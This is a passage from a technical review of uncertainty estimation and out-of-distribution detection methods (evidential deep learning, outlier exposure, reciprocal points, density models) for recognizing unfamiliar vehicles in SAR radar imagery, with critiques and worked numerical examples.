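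Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in the network at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and passing the same input through the network many times, so that each pass acts as a different member of an ensemble. Yang and Yee (2023), in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task*, cite Ian Osband's objection that the method estimates risk, not uncertainty. With a fixed dropout rate, the outputs keep varying no matter how much data the network has learned from, so their spread partly reflects the rate the engineer chose.

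The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It puts a bell curve around each trained weight, wide where changing the weight barely affects the training loss and narrow where it affects the loss a lot. In the simplest version, the variance is one divided by the curvature of the loss, so a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1. If a weight multiplies a feature that is almost always near zero for the known vehicles, the training data barely constrain it and its curve is wide. The logits for a new vehicle that activates this feature will vary widely from one draw of the weights to the next, unlike those for a new vehicle that activates only familiar features.

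All three methods require more computation as the number of members grows. Five networks need roughly five times the memory and computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout needs the memory of only one network, but it still takes longer because it usually requires 10 to 50 passes, which *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) described as infeasible for real-time critical systems. Suppose a drone's computer needs 10 milliseconds per chip and a scene contains 20 chips. One pass over the scene takes 0.2 seconds, and 30 passes in sequence take 6 seconds. Faster hardware has eased the problem since 2020, but a small aircraft still has limited power and cooling, and the detector needs the same processor.

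### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning is meant to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass through one network. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method. The US Army Research Laboratory, where Kaplan worked, and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the work.

The method replaces softmax with a function that can't output negative numbers, such as ReLU. The output for class k is its evidence, eₖ. Adding 1 gives αₖ = eₖ + 1, and S is the sum of these values over the K known classes. The estimated probability of class k is αₖ/S, and the uncertainty is K/S. With three known classes:

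| Evidence for T-72, BMP-2, ZIL-131 | S | Uncertainty K/S | Estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 0, 0 | 21 | 0.14 | 90.5%, 4.8%, 4.8% |
| 9, 9, 0 | 21 | 0.14 | 47.6%, 47.6%, 4.8% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 4 | 0.75 | 40.0%, 32.5%, 27.5% |

A chip with evidence of 9, 9 and 0 strongly resembles two known vehicles, while one with evidence of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 doesn't much resemble any of them. K/S depends only on the total evidence, so it is lower for the first chip.

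The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to every possible set of class probabilities. When they are 18 + 1, 1 and 1, the distribution concentrates around sets in which the target is almost certainly a T-72. When all three are 1, every set is equally likely, and K/S is 1.

In the theory of evidence that Sensoy and colleagues build on, an uncertainty of 0.75 means that 75% of the belief is assigned to the whole list of known classes, so the vehicle could be any of them. This is different from a 75% chance that the vehicle is new, and the engineer has to decide that a high value should count as "none of them". Manchingal's random-set network has the same limit because, although it can assign belief to sets such as "T-72 or BMP-2" as well as to single classes, every set contains only known classes.

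Training minimizes a loss for each image. Let yₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let p̂ₖ be the estimated probability αₖ/S. The main part of the loss is

Σ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + Σ p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) / (S + 1)

The left-hand sum penalizes wrong probabilities, and the right-hand sum penalizes a spread-out Dirichlet. For an image of a T-72, the loss is 0.02 with evidence of 18 for the T-72, 0.83 with no evidence, and 1.74 with evidence of 18 for the BMP-2. Training therefore rewards strong evidence for the correct class, but penalizes strong evidence for a wrong class more than no evidence.

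A regularizer then penalizes evidence for wrong classes. It sets the correct class's α to 1 and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the resulting Dirichlet distribution is from the uniform one. Sensoy and colleagues raise the penalty's weight gradually from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, because a strong penalty at the start could lead the network to assign zero evidence to difficult images before it has learned to classify them.

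Both parts of the loss use only images of known classes, so training does not force the evidence for an unseen tank to be low. Whether it is low depends on how the network generalizes.

Sensoy and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. They trained another on dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks from CIFAR-10 and tested it on the other five classes, some of which were fairly similar to the known ones, such as automobiles to trucks. The evidential network's predictions for unknown images had higher entropy than those of the Bayesian networks and the deep ensemble it was compared with. Its accuracy on the five known CIFAR-10 classes was 83%, against 76% for an ordinary network, 79% for the ensemble and 84% for dropout. But the comparison plots show entropy only for the unknown images, so a network that was less confident about everything would also look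 good on them. Nor do they show how many known images would be rejected by a threshold set to reject unknown ones.

In another demonstration, Sensoy and colleagues rotated a handwritten 1, and the network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. They present this as sensible because the network had not learned from rotated digits. But a rotated 1 still belongs to a known class, so epistemic uncertainty, like other scores, can respond to covariate shift as well as to a new class.

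### Radar and military uses

In radar imaging, researchers have applied these methods mainly to altered images and background clutter. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) trained Bayesian networks on MSTAR and used mutual information, a measure of disagreement among the sampled networks, to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. These images still show known vehicles. If the networks disagree about an altered image of a T-72, that is weak evidence that they would disagree about an unaltered image of an unfamiliar tank such as a T-62, because an attacker designs the changes to disturb the networks and an unfamiliar tank may not disturb them at all.

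Blomerus, Cilliers and colleagues (2022), in *Feedback-Assisted Automatic Target and Clutter Discrimination Using a Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network*, used a Bayesian network to separate targets from clutter in SAR images when the data distribution shifts. They used MSTAR and a NATO dataset that is not public. *Improved explainability through uncertainty estimation in automatic target recognition of SAR images* uses a Bayesian detector's epistemic uncertainty to mark regions of high and low confidence across a whole scene. An analyst could use this map to decide where to look first. However, separating targets from clutter is easier than recognizing that a tank is of a type absent from the training data.

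Work on other sensors has also addressed different problems. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) applies dropout to landmines and unexploded ordnance. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) compares an ensemble of three networks with an evidential network on civilian car radar. Overall accuracy was similar, but for closely spaced targets the ensemble's networks got about 90% right within each class, against 87% for the evidential network. The ensemble required roughly three times the computation. These figures measure accuracy on known categories, so they don't show which method is better at detecting unfamiliar objects.

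### Does evidential uncertainty measure missing knowledge?

The main criticism of evidential deep learning is that its uncertainty reflects the training objective more than what the network has yet to learn. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) begins with why ordinary training works. If 70 of 100 similar chips show a T-72, a suitable loss is lowest when the network outputs 70%, so training on the labels moves the network towards the right probability. But the labels provide no target for how uncertain the network should be about that 70%.

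Without a regularizer, a model gets the lowest loss by treating its estimated probability as completely certain. In the evidential loss above, if the estimated probabilities are held fixed, a larger S always reduces the right-hand sum and leaves the left-hand sum unchanged. Infinite evidence therefore minimizes the loss, whether the 70% came from 7 chips out of 10 or 70,000 out of 100,000.

A regularizer prevents this, but its weight, λ, then affects the reported uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and found the distribution over the coin's bias that minimized the loss. The table gives the average entropy of that distribution, where 0 means complete certainty about the bias and 9.97 means complete ignorance.

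| Weight λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

With the smallest penalty weight λ, ten tosses are enough for complete certainty. With the largest, 100,000 tosses leave as much uncertainty as 1,000 tosses do at λ = 0.1. Multiplying λ by 100 cancels out a hundredfold increase in data, which suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once for the whole set of tosses. Evidential networks apply it for every training image, so the total penalty grows with the data. Bengs and colleagues note that the influence of the prior then doesn't fade as it would in ordinary Bayesian learning.

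Shen and colleagues worked out the consequence for several widely used variants of the method. With ideal training, the network's Dirichlet parameters approach a fixed target:

αₖ = 1 + (1/λ) × (true probability of class k)

This formula does not include the amount of training data. If λ is 0.01, an unmistakable T-72 should get parameters of 101, 1 and 1, and an uncertainty of 3/103, or about 0.03, whether the training set had ten T-72s or ten thousand. In experiments on real images, test accuracy rose as networks were trained on more data, but mutual information stayed almost constant, when epistemic uncertainty about known classes should have fallen toward zero.

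The formula doesn't apply exactly to the original method, because Shen and colleagues' version of its loss penalizes evidence for every class, while Sensoy and colleagues exempt the correct one. The interpretation still fails with that exemption. Without a penalty on correct evidence, the loss for an unmistakable T-72 keeps falling as evidence for that class grows, so ideal training would push the uncertainty toward zero even with very few examples.

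Shen and colleagues think evidential networks often detect unfamiliar inputs well because they are a trained form of the energy score. Many variants set each α to the exponential of a logit, which makes S the same sum that the energy score uses. Energy is then −log S, and uncertainty is K/S, so the two rank every chip in the same order. In tests with CIFAR-10 as the known data and four other datasets as unknowns, smaller values of λ always improved AUROC. A smaller λ gives known inputs a larger target for S, which would widen the gap in S between known and unknown inputs if S stays low for the unknown ones.

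The critics disagree on some of the mathematics. Shen and colleagues argue that two of Bengs and colleagues' proofs are wrong because they give the entropy of a completely concentrated distribution as 0 when it should be minus infinity. They say that correcting this error invalidates a theorem about small values of λ, while their own result strengthens one about large values. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They define the correct uncertainty as the variation seen after retraining on many fresh datasets of the same size, and show that evidential training need not reproduce it.

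Much of this criticism may not matter to an engineer who only wants a threshold, because a score with no statistical meaning can still be higher for most unknown tanks than for most known ones. The criticism is more serious for the claim that made the method attractive, that it can tell lack of knowledge from an ambiguous image. Shen and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate, which is meant to measure the image's ambiguity, also changed with λ, a training setting that can't affect how ambiguous an image is.

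The proposed remedy brings back the ensemble during training. It trains several networks on different random subsets of the data, then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their answers, a step called distillation. The final network needs only one pass per chip, so the extra computation is done during training rather than on the aircraft. This method and an earlier one that distills an ordinary ensemble beat the other evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs, especially when the known data was CIFAR-100, a set with 100 classes. Some of the unfamiliar inputs were corrupted copies of known images, which an open-set recognizer should still name. Distillation would also copy any error that all the networks in the ensemble shared.

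Later work has tried to fix evidential training or has claimed less for it. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) addresses the problem that a network can't learn from an image that produces zero evidence for every class, because the training signal vanishes. Known targets that are hard to recognize could then continue to be classified as "unknown". *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) calculates evidence from each logit z as log(1 + *e*ᶻ), which approaches zero but never reaches it, so some signal remains.

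*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, acknowledges that evidential training doesn't in theory give the distribution the right shape. It treats the result as a useful approximation and uses an entropy regularizer and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a single point. The stopping point is another setting that affects the reported uncertainty, and engineers would have to choose it without examples of unknown targets.

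## The view that recognizers should be trained on stand-ins for the unknown

An evidential network is trained only on known classes, so it is never penalized for finding strong evidence of a T-72 when the vehicle belongs to none of them. Supporters of the view in this section would add that penalty by also training the network on stand-ins for unknown vehicles, so that it learns where each known class ends. A score-based method, by contrast, depends on unfamiliar vehicles falling outside the region that known ones occupy.

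Engineers don't have images of the real unknown target, so they train recognizers on stand-ins. These can be images of other objects, known vehicles temporarily treated as unknown, or artificial features computed from known vehicles. The method works only if a boundary that excludes the stand-ins also excludes the real unknowns.

### Outlier exposure

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure in 2018. An engineer collects a large set of images that show none of the known classes, called outliers, and trains the network on them alongside the usual labeled images. With K known classes, the loss is

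L = average of −log p(correct class) over known images + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ log pₖ over outliers

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is lowest when all K probabilities are equal, so the network learns not to favor any class when given an outlier. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. In the running example with three known classes, an outlier with logits of 6, 1 and 0 gets a 99.1% probability of being a T-72 and a penalty of 3.68. An even three-way split has the minimum penalty, 1.10. After training, the recognizer can use the same unknown scores as before, such as one minus the top probability. *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, 2025) describes the leading detection methods as largely based on the idea of training on outliers.

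A variant trains the energy score directly. It penalizes a known image when its energy rises above a limit *a*, and an outlier when its energy falls below a higher limit *b*. The penalty is the square of the distance to the limit. Unlike the softmax version, it also controls the overall level of the logits. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared six methods on photographs of plant diseases and found that energy-based fine-tuning detected unfamiliar inputs best while preserving accuracy on the known classes. Plant diseases, like tanks, can differ in small details, but results on leaf photographs are only indirect evidence about radar images.

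Neither loss determines where the boundary lies in the gap between known images and outliers. Suppose a feature is near 10 for T-72s and near 0 for the outliers. Boundaries at 5 and 9 both separate the two groups, but only the boundary at 9 rejects an unseen tank with a value of 8. An outlier at 8.5 would force the boundary above 8.5, so the recognizer would reject that tank. Stand-ins that resemble the known targets therefore matter more than a large number that are easy to tell apart from them.

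In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang (2023) blends known images with outliers and blends their labels in the same proportion. An outlier's label is split evenly among the known classes, so with three classes, an image that is half T-72 and half outlier gets a target of 66.7% for the T-72 and 16.7% for each of the others. The network should then lose confidence gradually as an image moves away from a known class. Zhang's tests use unseen types of aircraft, car, butterfly and bird as unknowns. These tests are close to the military problem because the unknowns differ from the knowns only in type. One aircraft split has 5,396 training images, 3,000 test images of known types and 333 images of unseen types.

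### An "other" class

Engineers can also label the outliers "other" and add an output for that label. Ordinary training then teaches the recognizer to choose "other" for anything that resembles the outliers. Like OpenMax, such a recognizer can work without a separate threshold.

The share of outliers in the training set acts as a hidden threshold because it affects how often the recognizer rejects targets. Suppose outliers make up half the training set and a well-trained network gives an image chip a 50% probability of "other". If outliers made up nine-tenths of the set instead, the same chip would get 90%. The "threshold-free" SAR network that Yue Li and colleagues published in 2024 should be judged like any other method, by how many known targets it rejects for each unknown one it catches. Critics also doubt that one added class can cover everything from a shed to an unfamiliar tank.

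### Unknowns made from known targets

SAR images are expensive to collect, so several teams have made their stand-ins from the known classes. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) describes training on many small tasks, each with its own set of known classes. One task might treat the T-62 as known and the BTR-60 as unknown, and another might do the reverse. These pseudo-unknowns are real radar images of military vehicles, so they resemble an unseen tank much more than a photograph or a patch of ground would. But the network also learns to identify each of them in other tasks, so it has features for recognizing them that it may lack for a truly new vehicle.

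Chen, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *An Open Set Recognition Method for SAR Targets Combining Unknown Feature Generation*, create unknowns in feature space, which avoids having to produce a realistic radar image:

1. Train a network that represents each known class by a prototype, a learned central point in feature space.
2. From each class, select the feature vectors with the smallest lengths. Vaze and colleagues likewise found that unknown objects tend to produce shorter feature vectors.
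3. Choose two of these vectors, hᵢ and hⱼ, from different classes and mix them: h = a·hᵢ + (1 − a)·hⱼ, where *a* is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Train the network to keep this mixture equally far from every prototype, while still placing known targets near their own.

After training, a Weibull fit to the largest distances in each class adjusts the scores, much as in OpenMax.

*Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) applies generated classes to the wider problem of predicting when a recognizer will fail. It gives them soft labels, which spread probability over several classes. At test time, measures of similarity and dissimilarity produce an "identifiability" score. A low score is meant to warn of either an unknown target or a known one that the recognizer may misname, so an analyst would still need to know which kind of failure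 to expect. The paper reports better results than other methods on two popular datasets.

### Reciprocal points

A reciprocal point is the opposite of a prototype: it represents everything that is *not* a given class. Guangyao Chen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020, and Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*, applied it to radar. For a feature vector h with m entries and the reciprocal point Pₖ of class k, they measure

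dₖ = ‖h − Pₖ‖² / m − h·Pₖ

The network applies softmax to these distances, so the most likely class is the one whose reciprocal point is *farthest* away. Training pushes T-72 images away from the "not a T-72" point. This moves known classes toward the edges of feature space, and the hope is that unknown targets will stay nearer the middle.

A second loss penalizes a known image if the first part of dₖ, the squared distance divided by m, exceeds a learned limit R. This keeps the classes from moving outward indefinitely. At test time, the recognizer answers "unknown" if dₖ for the predicted class is below R. A known target can keep the first part within R and still have a dₖ of at least R, because subtracting h·Pₖ raises dₖ when h and Pₖ point in opposite directions.

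Suppose R is 8 and softmax uses the distances without rescaling them. A chip with distances of 9, 4 and 3 for the T-72, BMP-2 and ZIL-131 gets a 99.1% probability of being a T-72, and the recognizer accepts it. A chip with distances of 6, 1 and 0 gets the same 99.1%, but the recognizer rejects it because 6 is less than 8. The T-72s and the other known vehicles determine the position of the "not a T-72" point, so the method doesn't need outliers.

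### Results on MSTAR

Chen and colleagues divided the ten MSTAR vehicles into known and unknown classes in five ways at each of three ratios. Their F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Method | 7 known, 3 unknown | 6 known, 4 unknown | 4 known, 6 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a threshold | 87.8 | 70.5 | 61.3 |
| Prototypes | 93.7 | 78.9 | 68.4 |
| Reciprocal points | 94.0 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| DIAS, which simulates unknowns of varying difficulty | 96.0 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
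| Mixed features with score correction | 96.9 | 84.7 | 74.3 |

The mixed-feature method had the highest score at every ratio, but the mixtures contributed little. With four known classes, F1 was 72.5 without them, so they added 1.8 of the 13.0 points by which the method beat softmax. The prototypes and the Weibull correction added the rest. Reciprocal points beat ordinary prototypes by less than one point at every ratio, so representing what lies outside a class gave almost no advantage over representing the class itself.

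Xiao and colleagues used one split, with seven known vehicles and the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as unknowns. The BTR-70 and T-72 have close relatives among the known vehicles (the BTR-60 and T-62), so the test is fairly hard. Their method reached an F1 of 89.6, compared with 87.1 for the yes-or-no classifiers of Safaei and colleagues, 86.3 for the maximum logit and 74.1 for OpenMax. The maximum logit needs no special training and was only 3.3 points behind. The scores combine all three unknown types, so they don't show how often the recognizer labelled a T-72 as a T-62.

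The unknowns made up 587 of the 2,425 test images, so a recognizer that named every known target correctly and never answered "unknown" would get 75.8% of the images right. If the study's accuracy figures are simple shares of correct answers, OpenMax did slightly worse, at 73.7%, while the reciprocal-point method reached 89.0%.

Part of that gain may not come from reciprocal points, because Xiao and colleagues also changed the network's first layer. They started its filters with patterns from a physical model of how parts of a vehicle scatter radar waves, instead of random values. In a closed-set test with very few training images, these filters raised accuracy from 53.3% to 62.7%. In the open-set test, the full method raised F1 from 72.5 to 89.6 compared with an ordinary network, but they didn't test a version with only one of the two changes.

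### Training for open-world operation

Nathan Inkawhich, whose affiliation in *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (Lakkapragada, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) is the US Air Force Research Laboratory, has led some of the most direct work on outlier exposure for radar targets. *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* (Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues, 2021) adds an adversarial step. Before the network trains on an outlier, an algorithm makes small changes to the image that push the network toward a confident wrong answer. The network then learns to spread its probability evenly on the altered image. In effect, the algorithm searches near each outlier for the version that the network is most likely to mistake for a known target, which turns an easy stand-in into a harder training example.

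They tested the method on SAMPLE, which pairs measured SAR images with synthetic ones, and report that it nearly doubled detection performance over the baseline in key settings. If the baseline was low, the method can still miss many unknowns. It also did well when all the training images were synthetic, which would help with vehicles that engineers can model on a computer but can't image by radar. In his Duke University dissertation, *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods*, Inkawhich (2021) adds that accuracy on known targets can improve too.

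Inkawhich, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Learning from the Deployment Environment*, replace some of the stand-ins with real examples. The recognizer goes through improved training before deployment. Operators then collect a small library of samples where it is working and use them to update the network. In tests on satellite scenes and SAR targets, tens or hundreds of samples were enough to greatly improve detection of difficult unknowns. The update only has to make the network better at rejecting a new target, not able to name it.

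The results depended heavily on the rules for adding and removing library samples and on the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. If someone files an unknown tank among the known targets, the network would learn to accept it. Updates that are too large could also make the network worse at recognizing the original classes. The library can't help with the first encounter, when the recognizer has only its earlier training.

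### How well do the stand-ins match the unknowns?

The stand-ins in these studies range from unrelated images to samples of the operating environment itself.

| Study | Stand-ins in training | Unknowns in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues, adversarial outlier exposure | A large, varied set of unlabeled images | Vehicles left out of SAMPLE training, and inputs of varying similarity |
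| Inkawhich and colleagues, learning in deployment | Samples from the operating environment | Unfamiliar SAR targets and satellite scenes |
| *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* | Other known vehicles | MSTAR vehicles |
| Chen and colleagues | Mixtures of known vehicles' features | Three, four or six MSTAR vehicles |
| Xiao and colleagues | No outliers, only the other known vehicles | BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 |

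Outliers from another dataset can give the network a shortcut. If the known vehicles all stand on MSTAR's grassland and the outliers come from a different radar, the network can learn to tell the radars apart instead of the objects. Shaya found with MSTAR that a network can also learn a lot from the surroundings. A detector that relied on such differences between the datasets would not flag an unfamiliar tank imaged by the same radar on the same grass.

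Mixed features avoid that problem but cover only the straight lines between pairs of known targets. A new tank that activates a feature no known vehicle uses would lie off all of these lines, and so might a T-72 lookalike just beyond the T-72's cluster. Chen and colleagues plotted generated and real unknown features together and concluded that the generated ones represent the real distribution well. However, their plots compress many dimensions into two, and the real unknowns were other MSTAR vehicles.

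The unknowns in a test can also influence a method before it is scored. Inkawhich and colleagues describe the outlier set in their 2021 study as "containing samples from the OOD set". If those samples included the vehicle types used as unknowns in the test, the result would show that the network can reject vehicles it has already seen without class labels. If the phrase means only objects outside the known classes, the result is better evidence of how the network handles new types. The dissertation's description of the set as a diverse sampling of OOD data fits the second reading better.

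Chen and colleagues plotted open-set F1 against two settings, the share of short feature vectors to mix and the share of large distances in the Weibull fit. Making this plot requires images of the unknowns, as does Sun and colleagues' comparison of pass rates. Xiao and colleagues' limit R is easier to defend because the network learns it from known targets alone.

A stronger test would keep the stand-ins separate from the final unknowns and fix every setting before using the unknowns. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) provides material for such a test by adding the rest of the public MSTAR data to SAMPLE as outliers and target variants.

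Ekim, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), who work on satellite images, object in *Distribution Shifts at Scale* that existing detection methods either assume access to out-of-distribution data or reduce performance on the main task. Their own method leaves the trained classifier unchanged but still uses data from an unknown distribution, which it labels "familiar" or "unfamiliar" by comparing features with those of the training data.

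## The view that a classifier trained only on known targets cannot do this

Score thresholds, uncertainty estimates and most stand-in methods start with a network trained to tell known targets apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that starting there is the mistake. For example, a network trained to separate cars from trucks might be shown a picture of a dog. Its training did not reward it for learning what separates dogs from vehicles. If the dog happens to share the features the network uses to recognize trucks, it will classify the dog as a truck with high confidence.

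A user wants to know whether an object comes from outside the known classes, but these scores measure other things. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, while softmax, the maximum logit and energy measure how well the known labels fit. Li and colleagues accept that these quantities sometimes differ for unknown objects, but nothing in training makes them differ. They conclude that the approach is misspecified (it estimates the wrong quantity) and that a better formula can't fix it.

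If a recognizer is trained on trucks and only one tank, the T-72, it can tell them apart by the turret. It may therefore not learn to use the number of road wheels, which distinguishes the T-72, with six on each side, from the T-62, with five.

### Features that overlap, and features that distract

Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

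To see how much of this problem remains in larger networks, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unknown images: ImageNet-OOD (photographs from categories outside ImageNet's 1,000), Textures (close-ups of textures) and iNaturalist (pictures of wild species). For each pairing of network and set, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of known and unknown images, then tested it on images it had not seen. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from the actual unknowns, which a working detector never has. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder sets. They treat one minus its AUROC as irreducible error, meaning error that no score based on those features can remove.

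That limit is approximate, because a linear oracle draws a flat boundary, while Mahalanobis distance draws a curved one and could in principle do better. The strict claim is only that two vehicles with the same feature vector have the same value on every score computed from the features, including the logit scores.

Detection can also fail when the useful information is present but hidden among irrelevant features. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, and a new tank differs from the T-72 in one of them, by four standard deviations. A detector that used only that feature would reach an AUROC of 0.995. Mahalanobis distance adds up the deviations in all 100, and random variation in the other 99 lowers the AUROC to about 0.77.

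Li and colleagues measured this effect by projecting the features onto a smaller number of dimensions, chosen with the help of the unknown images. Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best dimensions for one set of unknowns were poor for others. In one vision transformer, dimensions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wild species. An engineer who doesn't know what the unknown looks like therefore can't know which dimensions to keep.

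### Logits that are wrong about novelty

With logit scores, doubt about the label counts as evidence that an object is new. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network's prediction can be uncertain even though the images are familiar. When Li and colleagues used logit scores to separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A SAR chip that shows two known vehicles parked side by side could cause a false alarm for the same reason.

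The opposite error, labeling an unfamiliar object as a known one, is more dangerous in targeting. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks labeled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labeled real trucks. Larger ImageNet networks distinguished striped textures from known images at about chance level.

Li and colleagues then measured FPR95, the share of unknowns accepted as known, for 14 networks on all three sets of unknowns. It averaged 66.5% for softmax and more than 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy. The average covers a wide range, as these results show:

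| Network | ImageNet-OOD, softmax | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, softmax | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-L/14, pretrained on captioned images | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| ViT-G/14, pretrained on internet-scale data | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

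The problem also occurs with text. A language model that sorts pairs of sentences by logical relationship was 96.3% accurate on its own test data, but it accepted at least 95% of the examples from a dataset built from image captions, which is no better than random guessing.

### What the usual remedies change

Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain about images that stand in for unknown classes. Li and colleagues applied it to a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs from other categories as outliers. Detection improved on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look unlike the outliers. But accuracy on known classes fell, and it fell by more than 10% under covariate shift, which was tested with images from other photograph collections and copies of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur, snow or fog. A target recognizer trained this way might catch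 more unfamiliar tanks but fail more often to name a T-72 in bad weather. Inkawhich found in radar work that a related method could improve accuracy on known targets, so the loss of accuracy may depend on the outliers and the training procedure.

Adding an "unseen" class gives a network a way to reject unfamiliar objects, but what it learns to reject depends on the examples in that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unseen" examples. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This is a harsh test of the method, because two categories are a very small sample of everything else. But years earlier, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) had called the diversity of a "none" class the most prohibitive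 obstacle, because a model would need to be much more complex to capture it.

Epistemic uncertainty has a different weakness because it should shrink as training data grow. With unlimited images of known vehicles, a Bayesian network's uncertainty about its weights could vanish even though unfamiliar tanks still existed. Li and colleagues put a Bayesian last layer on a fixed network and trained it to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network. An uncertainty estimate that correctly shrinks with more data can therefore become worse at detecting new classes. Shen and colleagues found another problem with evidential networks, whose reported uncertainty stays almost constant when it should fall.

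The experiment isn't conclusive for every Bayesian method. Weights on features that only a new vehicle activates can stay uncertain no matter how many T-72 examples the network trains on. The members of an ensemble may also learn different features from one another, which isn't possible with a single fixed network.

Combining scores did not help consistently either. Adding softmax to Mahalanobis distance improved detection of textures for some networks, but offered no clear advantage on the other two sets. Neither score can distinguish two vehicles that have the same features.

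### Why a model of the known data is not a detector

An alternative to the classifier is a generative model, which learns p(x | known), the probability density of the known images, and treats a low density as a sign of an unknown. This density measures how common an image is among the knowns, but a detector must compare that with how common the image is among the unknowns. By Bayes' rule, the ranking it needs comes from the ratio p(x | unknown) / p(x | known), and training on knowns provides only the denominator.

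Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement that averages 0 for known objects and 2 for unknown objects, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A perfect density model flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A detector that flags only high values gets 0.92, even though it corresponds to a very inaccurate model of the known data. If the unknowns averaged −2 instead, the same detector would get 0.08. An engineer would need to know something about the unknowns to choose which side to flag.

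Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density also depends on how the engineer records the data. Stretching part of a scale spreads the data there more thinly and lowers the density, without removing any information. For example, in a radar image of uniform rough ground, the brightness x of a single pixel follows an exponential distribution with density *e*⁻ˣ, if the average is 1. The darkest pixels have the highest density, so they look the most normal. If the engineer stores the logarithm of brightness instead, as radar engineers often do, the density becomes x·*e*⁻ˣ. Pixels of average brightness now look the most normal, and the darkest look very unusual. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of scale can make every point equally dense, or give points almost any ranking. They conclude that density-based detection relies on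 unstated assumptions about which differences matter, and that engineers should state them.

The failures also occur in practice. Le Lan and Dinh point to earlier studies in which generative models trained on CIFAR-10 did not recognize photographs of house numbers as outliers. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), Choi, Yoon and colleagues report that such models frequently give a particular kind of outlier a suspiciously high likelihood, and they propose a likelihood ratio that they say detects outliers better. Li and colleagues tested a newer design, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet. It did reasonably well on wild species but failed badly on textures, and it could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately despite not having trained on any. They also found that as they made the density model behind Mahalanobis distance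 progressively worse at describing known features, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily rose.

### What can be learned from known examples alone

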